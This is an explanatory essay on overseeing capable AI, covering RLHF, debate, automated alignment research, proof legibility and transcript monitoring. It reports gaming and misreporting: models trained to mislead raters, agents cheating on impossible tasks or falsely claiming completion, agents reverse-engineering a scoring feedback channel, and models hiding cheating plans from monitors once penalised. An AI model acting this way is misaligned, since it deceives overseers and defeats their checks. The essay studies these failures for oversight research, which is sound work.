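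OpenAI's reviewer is an AI critic in production, but no second machine defends the code, as one would in a debate, and the developer has to settle any disagreement alone. Brown-Cohen and colleagues sketch how a debate might go. A critic says that a function returns the wrong value, and the machine that wrote the code traces the calculation to defend it. The critic disputes one call to a library, the other machine cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The developer then only has to look up the version number, which takes much less than an hour.

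## What happens when a machine is trained on judgements people cannot make well?

Researchers hope that debate and AI critics will improve people's judgements. But developers also train models on judgements made without such help, and these models can learn people's mistakes along with their standards.

### From ratings to a training signal

Researchers call training on people's choices between answers reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model scores each answer so that the difference between two scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. In the usual formula, an answer with score r₁ beats an answer with score r₂ with probability

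1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

An answer that people prefer three times out of four therefore scores about 1.1 points higher than the other answer. If people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the wrong answer gets the higher score.

Training then makes high-scoring answers more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version that multiplies the probability of an answer with score r by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger β means that training favours high-scoring answers more strongly.

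Suppose that raters like a model's correct answers and its hidden mistakes equally, and training multiplies the probability of both by ten relative to obvious mistakes:

| Answer | Before training | Weight | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 10 | 68.5% |
| Obvious mistake | 30% | 1 | 4.1% |
| Hidden mistake | 20% | 10 | 27.4% |

After training, the model is right more often, but raters would catch only 13% of its mistakes, down from 60% before. If raters preferred the hidden mistakes to the correct answers, accuracy could fall too. With a weight of 30 for hidden mistakes, the model would be right only 44% of the time.

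Shapira and colleagues prove that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when answers that show it have a higher average weight than answers that don't. They apply this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. Because an answer's weight grows exponentially with its score, a few sycophantic answers with very high scores can outweigh many low-scoring ones. Mild training can therefore reduce sycophancy while stronger training increases it.

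They also propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. This remedy works for a fault that developers already know about and can measure.

### An experiment with real raters, and its critics

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with the model's argument for it. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on tests they wrote.

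The reading task used two reward models. The researchers trained one on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a third, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which was close to how the students checked them. People accepted more wrong answers after training in all three cases:

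| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy barely changed. After training, they invented more convincing evidence, defended wrong answers more consistently, and wrote tangled programs that passed the students' tests. One of these programs passed only 27% of the full set of tests for its problem. The program the model wrote for the same problem before this training passed 58%, but was easier to recognise as wrong.

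Later work casts doubt on how much this reveals about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the original study's code. They found that it cut the passages so short during training that the model usually couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models didn't receive the passages at all, so they could only reward an argument for sounding right.

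Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment that used general preferences, with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't rerun the other two experiments or repeat the tests with people. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but argue that the original reading experiment probably exaggerates the effect.

The original result is still useful evidence of what happens when whoever gives the rewards can't see what makes an answer right. Training can then reward little except persuasion. A person rating research they don't understand may be in much the same position, though the model doing the research might at least have the right answer.

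A later experiment, in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), also found that answers can gain approval while becoming less honest. RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression).

### Misleading research without sabotage

The same problem could affect AI agents that do alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a series of increasingly capable agents, each of which helps people estimate the probability that the next one is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimate is low enough, people deploy the next agent. Bowkis and colleagues argue that these estimates could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the research.

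Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can safely test a very powerful agent by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe. Researchers have to measure something else, such as its answers on honesty tests or signals inside the model, and then judge what the results imply. Judging this is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, because people make systematic errors in it. If people train agents on these flawed judgements, the agents' research will contain the kinds of mistakes that reviewers miss.

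Other sciences have this problem too, but physicists could correct their mistake about the aether by doing more experiments. People might discover a mistaken safety assessment only after the dangerous agent was in use. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must make these judgements reliably the first time, and that ordinary human feedback can't teach them to.

Human researchers also make mistakes that their colleagues miss, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find, apart from the effect of training on approval. One is that agents make different kinds of mistakes from humans. For example, an agent testing whether another model is scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

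Agents can also produce far more research than people have time to review carefully. Some of it may eventually rest on arguments that no person can follow, and reviewers would then be unable to recognise a mistake even when they read it.

Many of the errors agents make today are easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Researchers can recognise these claims as false because they know the tasks are impossible. They won't have that advantage when an agent reports on an open question.

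### Five studies that share an assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it reports its own uncertainty correctly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is unsafe, and researchers run five studies that a safe model always passes and an unsafe model passes 20% of the time. If the studies are independent, an unsafe model passes all five with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, so five passes reduce the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 0.03%.

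Now suppose that all five studies assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and that there is a 10% chance that this is false. If it is false, the model passes every study whether or not it is safe. The calculation becomes:

P(five passes, if unsafe) = 0.9 × 0.2⁵ + 0.1 ≈ 0.1003

P(unsafe, after five passes) = 0.1003 / (0.1003 + 1) ≈ 9.1%

The risk is about 300 times higher than it seemed. Fifteen more studies that share the assumption would hardly reduce it, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the assumption is false. But one pass in an equally good study that doesn't depend on the assumption would reduce the risk to about 2%.

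This calculation is easy only because the example gives the shared assumption and the chance that it is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers will recognise some connections, such as two papers using the same technique, but miss others. Agents may share weights and training data, human reviewers may share biases, and a whole field may share a method. Connections can also appear suddenly: if a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had ruled this out could fail at once.

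An agent could pick the few most important studies, which would leave fewer connections to work out, but people would then have to trust its choice. Safety engineers have proposed using a network of probabilities to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. This makes the known connections explicit, but people still have to find the others.

Bowkis and colleagues say that debate and similar methods don't yet solve this problem either. Most of these methods assume that the answers to smaller questions are easy to combine, which isn't true when the answers are probabilities that depend on one another.

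### Learning from a weaker teacher

If people can't give good feedback on a task, developers can try to improve the feedback, for example through debate. The main alternative is to train the model on tasks that people can judge and rely on its good behaviour carrying over, or generalising, to tasks they can't.

In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, developers want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest, but they can't reliably score such designs. They could instead train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because those predictions are easy to score. An agent that did this well might have learned a lot about what makes models dishonest. But if the existing tests are poor measures of honesty, the agent may have learned little more than the quirks of those tests.

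In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed an experiment in which a weak model stands in for people and a strong model stands in for a machine more capable than they are. If the strong model does better than the weak model that taught it, this is called weak-to-strong generalisation. The method, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes it, has three steps:

1. Researchers train the weak model on correct answers, which makes it the teacher.
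2. They train the strong model on the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones.
3. They train another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, measures how much of the possible improvement the strong model achieved:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 85%, the PGR is 15/25, or 0.6. If the student is right only 55% of the time, the PGR is −0.2, because the student does worse than its teacher.

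A student model can do better than its teacher because of what it learned in earlier training. Suppose the teacher labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and makes mistakes at random. The simplest pattern that fits most of the labels is whether the reviewer liked the film, which the student may already be able to recognise. But if the teacher always mistakes sarcasm for praise, the student can learn to make the same mistake.

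This is a problem for the comparison with people, who make systematic mistakes on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training that makes the student more confident in its own predictions. This can help the student ignore bad labels, provided that its predictions are better than the labels.

The student doesn't always benefit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested cases where the images used to train the student differed from those the teacher had learned from. The student was worse than the teacher with 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), the student improved more when it was closer in size to the teacher. The second result is discouraging for people who hope to supervise machines far more capable than themselves, though it fits the idea of moving up to more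 capable models in small steps.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a weak and a strong model and asked them to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR) on the task of predicting which of two chat replies people prefer. Two human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of adjusting earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

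Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also worked on other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second method the researchers tried scored 0.75 in mathematics, but in coding it made the student worse than its teacher.

The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's training systems. The method, which had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, estimates how often the teacher errs on different kinds of example and combines these estimates with the strong model's own preferences. It produced no significant improvement on Sonnet 4, whose preferences on the company's data were too weak to correct the labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that a better way of eliciting the model's preferences might have helped.

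The agents also found ways to cheat that the researchers had not predicted. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, and got back a PGR score each time. An agent could work out the correct label for an item by changing its prediction and seeing whether the score went up or down. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they didn't need the teacher. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but the agents found new ways to cheat after each fix.

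A little human direction did help. The nine agents made much more progress when the researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point than when the agents chose freely and soon settled on similar ideas. A fixed sequence of steps made the results worse. This resembles Sumner's run on the Riemann hypothesis, where direction helped more at the start than in the details.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents the more practical task of developing training methods to reduce ten known faults in small models, including sycophancy, deception and a tendency to reveal private information. For each fault, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and received no credit if any benchmark failed to improve.

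The best-scoring method for each of the ten faults also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues tested further also helped on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. Using several measures of the same fault therefore seems to matter a lot.

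The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150. But starting new agents from the human ideas didn't improve their results. For faults that researchers can already measure well, people may now contribute more by choosing measures than by suggesting methods.

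### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Somebody knew how to score even the benchmark that Chen and colleagues hid from the agents. On tasks that people can score, a model that tries to give the right answer can earn the same reward as one that tries to give the answer its checker will accept. The two behave differently only when the checker is wrong, so developers can't tell from a perfect record on these tasks which kind of model they have trained.

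In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests looking at how a model's behaviour changes as tasks get harder. In his example, people can judge physics problems of difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not level 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some evidence that a model trained on levels 1 and 2 would also do well on level 3. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation.

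The weakness of this test is that people can check both ends of the step from level 1 to level 2, but only one end of the step from level 2 to level 3. A stronger test would use questions that the people giving feedback can't judge but someone else can. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that are hard for novices but easy for experts, and finished research projects whose results came out after the model's training data ended.

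Researchers could train a model on medical questions using only ratings from people without medical training, then have doctors grade its answers. The most informative questions would be those where the untrained raters preferred a common misconception. If the model still gave the correct answer, it probably learned more than to produce answers its raters prefer. Repeating this in many fields, with increasingly large gaps in knowledge between raters and experts, could show where models stop answering correctly despite their raters' misconceptions.

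No such test can include questions that nobody can answer yet, so researchers would also need a theory of why training generalises as it does. A model that deliberately behaved well during tests could pass all of them. Carlsmith therefore wants researchers to look inside models for signs of deception as well as studying their behaviour.

### Judging the work and judging how it was made

Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues about automating alignment research, partly because people don't have to judge work by its content alone. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone can read it and try to follow the claims, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation. They can also consider the reputations of the professors who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it, which is process-focused evaluation.

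People usually combine the two. Carlsmith's example is a manager who can find an employee's accidental bugs but not bugs the employee deliberately hid. Suppose that 10% of program changes contain a bug, and the manager catches 95% of accidental bugs but only 20% of hidden ones. A change that passes review then has about a 0.6% chance of containing a bug if all the bugs are accidental, and about an 8% chance if all of them are hidden. Good evidence that the employee is honest therefore makes the same review much more reassuring.

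With AI, process-focused evaluation means studying how a model generalises and what goes on inside it. Carlsmith acknowledges that this is harder than judging a colleague's motives, because people have much more experience with other people. But the agents he has in mind only need to match the best human researchers, whose work people already evaluate. Companies that want AI to do biology or product design will also have commercial reasons to solve many of the same problems.

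Carlsmith thinks that people can evaluate experimental alignment research about as well as other experimental science, because a doubtful interpretation usually makes testable predictions. Conceptual research, such as deciding on an overall safety strategy, is harder to evaluate because people can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first, then using it to test and improve the methods for judging conceptual research.

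Chen and colleagues' results support the first half of this plan, at least for faults that researchers can measure. The second half is less certain. Carlsmith agrees that combining experimental results into a risk estimate is partly conceptual, but expects people could do most of the conceptual work needed for agents as good as the best human researchers. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to get some of that work systematically wrong.

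Bowkis and colleagues also suggest a way to make the evidence easier for people to review. One agent would periodically condense a large body of research into a few new experiments, and a second agent would try to predict the research's conclusions from those experiments alone. The first agent would score higher when these predictions were more accurate. People could then study a few experiments closely instead of skimming thousands of papers. But if the original papers all shared a false assumption, the new experiments could be misleading even if the second agent predicted the papers' conclusions perfectly.

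## Can the machine's work be made understandable afterwards?

If agents condensed thousands of papers into a few experiments, people could study those experiments closely. Mathematicians are already trying something similar with proofs that machines found and computers checked.

### Digesting a proof

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) describes how a proof becomes part of mathematics. After finding and checking a proof, mathematicians have to write it up clearly. Others then work through it until they can use its ideas in their own research. Eventually textbooks present the result in a more general form, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this last stage the most valuable and the one AI can speed up least.

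Tao expects AI to cause "proof indigestion", in which correct proofs pile up faster than people can write up, referee or absorb them. He suggests that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would treat a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede define a proof as something people can share and understand, and conclude that AI hasn't proved the Riemann hypothesis. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof", because the Lean check establishes that the hypothesis is true whether or not anyone knows why.

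People have understood some machine proofs much faster than others. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that number theorists had worked out how the proof worked within two weeks. They included Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it used. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and the familiarity of those ideas probably explains why they understood it so quickly.

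On the day of the full Riemann proof, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three new results by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a readable proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and the least was the Riemann proof. Kevin Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians want to know why. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, speak.

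### Shorter and more readable versions

Alpöge's own written version of the Riemann proof did not make it easier to understand. He called its 250,000 pages an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

Others soon produced better editions, including a shorter one by Anthropic employees and Claude. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) gives its length as about 300,000 lines of Lean, 1/58 the length of the original. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo gives 76,000 lines for a version from 25 November, so the two counts may cover different editions or different sets of files. At ten seconds a line, the original would take about 24 working years to read, and the shorter edition would take about five months by McBurnett's count or five weeks by Rubinstein's.

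The shortened proof is still code, so people have also tried to explain the argument in words, and McBurnett lists several attempts. Rubinstein had Claude, Codex and Gemini write a 265-page exposition, then published a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that identifies the steps accepted on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map that links the argument to the Lean code line by line.

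AI wrote much of this, and Tao warns that AI exposition often dwells on trivialities and rushes through the most interesting parts. It can also be so polished that every step looks equally easy. When a person writes a proof, the difficult parts tend to leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. Tao learned a lot from struggling through Jean Bourgain's papers, and a more polished text would have given him less to struggle with. His annotated copy of one of the papers, from 1991, records his frustration.

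Somebody also has to want to explain the machine's work. *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026) argues that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new, and that OpenAI neglected this duty when it spread 372 results over 719 files. *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) invites students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite the OpenAI papers. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that new proofs have traditionally earned.

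The work of translating a proof into Lean can teach people about the proof. About ninety people and their coding agents did this with Masullo's 940-page draft. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. But an AI doing the translation can also repair a mistake without pointing it out.

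### When the readable proof isn't the checked proof

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true statement, that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more. The proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, but p(0) is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original proof was sound.

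OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release has the same kind of mismatch. One step in the written proof reverses an operation N on a function F and bounds the size of the result. Write ‖G‖ₘ for the largest value reached by a function G or any of its derivatives up to order m. The written proof and the closest Lean theorem then state, with constants C and K:

Written proof: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

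The Lean bound is weaker because it depends on one more derivative of F, which can be much larger. For example, if F is the wave sin(20πy), each differentiation multiplies its height by about 63. The weaker bound was evidently enough for the Lean proof, but it doesn't prove the paper's stronger bound.

A referee could probably settle that difference by hand. Another mismatch is more serious because both the result and the method differ. In an argument that two solutions must be identical, the written proof bounds the effect of pressure using one quantity, while the Lean code proves a bound that also involves a second quantity.

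Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean's acceptance of a translated proof is no evidence that the written proof is right, though they don't say the written proof is wrong. An AI translator typically uses the written proof as a guide and revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. This procedure doesn't reward the translator for keeping the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the translator can succeed only by finding another.

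Translating the Lean code back into English doesn't solve the problem, because somebody then has to check the new translation. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than deciding whether any given program will eventually stop, which no program can do. No program can therefore translate every text perfectly, but it is still possible to compare one paper carefully with one file. ChatGPT described each of the two Navier–Stokes mismatches in a little over three minutes, but people still had to confirm them, which was slow.

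Torres points out that the Riemann proof avoided this problem because it had no written version. Several written versions now exist. A reader could follow all 73 pages of Adriazola's account and understand an argument that Lean never checked. If that argument is valid, the theorem has two proofs. If it isn't, the reader is still right to be certain of the theorem, because Lean checked a proof of it, but is wrong about why it is true. Naskręcki's links to the code let a reader compare a doubtful passage with what Lean accepted.

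The same gap can occur outside mathematics. An agent's summary of a software change may describe what the change was meant to do, while the tests ran on what it actually does. If the two differ, an overseer who reads only the summary approves behavior that nobody tested.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to write clearly in the first place. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to get correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, included several methods for each problem, and eventually became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still correct. OpenAI reports that people given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was valid made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised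 ones.

The researchers then trained two models against each other, a large "prover" that writes solutions and a small "verifier" that judges them:

1. They train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns rewards for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
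3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and start another round.

Suppose a problem says that a coat costs 25% more than a £40 hat. A sneaky solution might multiply 40 by 0.25, take £10 as the coat's price and make no further errors. A verifier trained on many such solutions learns to check whether the first equation matches the problem's wording. A helpful solution then scores well if it makes that step easy to check.

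After several rounds, people could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as those from the original model, and more of the solutions were correct. But the prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The method worked with verifiers that used about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A much smaller verifier made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read.

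The experiment used only easy problems with known answers, so it doesn't show that the method would work for research whose results nobody can verify. Still, solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check, which is encouraging.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the tax by training one model only to solve problems and a second to translate its solutions into a form that a weaker model can check. The solver then doesn't have to trade accuracy for clarity, but readers see the translator's account, which may differ from how the solver found the answer. That difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the solver will do next, though not to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right.

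### Does written reasoning show where an answer came from?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to questions, such as a note that a professor favours answer C, and looked at the cases where the hint changed a model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the models gave some other justification. Those models are now old, but Mitchell and colleagues raised the same problem with agents in 2026.

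A model's written reasoning can still be useful. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a model which cheated on programming tasks often wrote down its plan to cheat, so a second model could detect the cheating by reading the plan. When the researchers penalised such thoughts during training, the model learned to cheat without writing them down. An overseer can therefore take an admission of cheating seriously, but should be cautious about treating the lack of one as evidence that the model didn't cheat.

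Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's reasoning to read well could encourage the model to hide its intentions. This is another reason to keep the reasoning separate from the explanation.

### Turning records into findings

Even honest reasoning doesn't help if nobody has time to read it. A single collection of agent transcripts can contain 400 million tokens (words and parts of words), or roughly 300 million words, which would take a person about ten working years to read.

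Specialised AI assistants now do some of this reading. A user of Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, can start with a vague question, such as whether an agent is cheating on its tests. Docent shows the user examples from the transcripts and asks what the user would count as cheating, until the question is precise enough to answer with evidence.

A good finding is one the user can test without trusting the assistant. Suppose the assistant reports that an agent deletes failing tests when its instructions mention a deadline. The user can read the transcripts the assistant cites, then run the agent on the same tasks with and without the deadline and count the deletions.

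Checking that the assistant hasn't missed anything is harder. The user can read a random sample of the transcripts that it didn't flag. If 1% of them contained a deletion, 300 random transcripts would all be clean only about 5% of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A clean sample of that size is therefore fairly good evidence that the assistant missed fewer than one in a hundred. It reveals little about a fault that occurs once in a million runs, or one the user wouldn't recognise.

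Other assistants describe what happens inside a model. In 2024 Transluce trained a small model to describe the inputs that activate a given neuron, one of the simple units that make up a neural network. The researchers scored each description by how well another model could use it to predict when the neuron would be active. The small model did better than GPT-4, a much larger general model. A description could still score well while suiting the predicting model more than a human reader, so the researchers also compared the descriptions with ones written by people.

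Training an agent to avoid whatever these assistants find can teach it to deceive them, though developers will be tempted to do it. Keeping the assistants for audits reduces this risk, but developers then can't use the findings to correct the agent directly.

### Teaching grandmasters

The chess concepts from AlphaZero are a rarer case, because the researchers tried to teach people something that no written explanation contained. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* represents each concept as a direction in the program's internal numbers. To test the approach, the researchers pushed those numbers in the directions for concepts that people already have names for, and AlphaZero solved more puzzles on those themes. Unlike written reasoning, the directions therefore come with some evidence that they capture something the program uses to choose moves.

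One of the four grandmasters had a rating between 2600 and 2700, and the other three were between 2700 and 2800. Each studied three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept on their own, then saw AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations for the same puzzles. Finally, they solved four new puzzles per concept without help. The preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, gives these results:

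| Grandmaster | Puzzles per stage | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's moves and 24 of 52 afterwards. These numbers are small, and one player improved by only a single puzzle. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may come from easier puzzles or from getting used to the format. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* that machines can teach at the highest human level. The results point that way, but four players are too few to show how reliable such teaching is.

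In one puzzle, the natural move was to develop a bishop to its best square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to provoke the opponent into attacking it with a pawn, and then brought it back. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king and made a later queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster who studied this concept found none of AlphaZero's four plans before studying it and two of four new ones afterwards.

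### Telling understanding from the feeling of it

Another grandmaster did less well with the concept of giving up material for space. The player found the right move in an early puzzle, looked through AlphaZero's plan and commented, "Seems convincing to me." In a new puzzle on the same concept, the player considered AlphaZero's move and rejected it. Asking the player only whether the explanation made sense would not have revealed this difficulty in applying the concept.

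A better test is to take the explanation away and ask the reader for predictions about new cases. For the Riemann proof, the new case could be one of the controls from Sumner's run, a function for which the hypothesis is false. The proof must fail for that function, and someone who understands the proof should be able to say at which step, while someone who has only read a smooth exposition probably could not.

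An overseer can take a similar test on an agent. After studying an explanation of how the agent behaves, the overseer predicts what the agent will do in 20 new situations, each with two equally likely outcomes. Guessing would give ten correct predictions on average, and 15 or more only about 2% of the time. But an overseer who knows nothing about the agent may still do well by assuming it will do the sensible thing. The test should therefore include cases where the agent does something unexpected, and compare the overseer's score with the scores of people who haven't seen the explanation.

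The person also has to make the predictions unaided. McBurnett reports that within ten days of the Riemann proof, the company Axiom had extended the proof's method to whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems. Applying a method to new cases is normally good evidence of understanding it, but when AI does much of the work, the extension may show only that a machine can use the method. A person who wants to direct the next extension could still be unable to explain why the original proof works.

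## How can an organisation show that its people still have real authority?

Somebody usually has to approve the work of an organisation's AI agents, but a signature doesn't show whether the signer could explain what the agents did. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes how reviewers in software teams come to approve code they don't understand. Reviewers with too much code to read start to rely on substitutes, such as a green mark showing that the automatic tests passed. Once agents produce code faster than people can check it, reviewers still have the formal authority to approve it, but nobody understands it well enough to take responsibility for the approval. Adding more automatic tests can make this worse, because reviewers then look at the code itself even less.

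### Authority and signatures

A person who signs off on a decision has real authority only if they could have changed the outcome. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that people need both understanding and control to intervene. Suppose a manager has to approve each new version of a hospital's booking software, but the committee that hears objections meets only after the release. Even if the manager spots a fault, they have no control over whether that version is released.

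An outsider could test whether people at the hospital still have real authority by asking when the manager last refused a release, and whether the refusal held. Approval records won't show that authority, and a refusal that held shows only that people can stop the work. To show that people also steer it, the hospital would need cases where somebody's answer changed what the agents built.

People can be blamed for things they don't control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but in their case the nearest person takes the blame and the technology is protected. The driver in the 2018 Uber crash, who bore all the criminal liability, nearly fits this description.

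Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a person's responsibility should be proportional to their ability to check and intervene. If a job makes checking impossible, whoever designed the job should answer for the result.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it and interpret its output. They must also be able to override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

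Article 26 of the Act requires human overseers to be competent, but the Act doesn't say how to measure competence. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) slightly overstates the problem when it says that the Act specifies the presence of a human but not the conditions of that human's competence. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, also complains that nobody explains how to comply or who the overseer should be.

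The duties don't apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, says the duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. AI research and ordinary software development aren't on the high-risk list, so Article 14 won't require AI companies to show that their researchers understand the code their agents write.

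### What an overseer has to understand

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) defines "understand" more precisely by distinguishing direct grasp from warranted deference. A person with direct grasp can reconstruct and defend part of the case for a system's safety. A person who defers can't, but knows what that part contributes and has good reasons to trust whoever produced it. For example, a hospital manager may not know how a security test works, but should know what would follow if its result were wrong.

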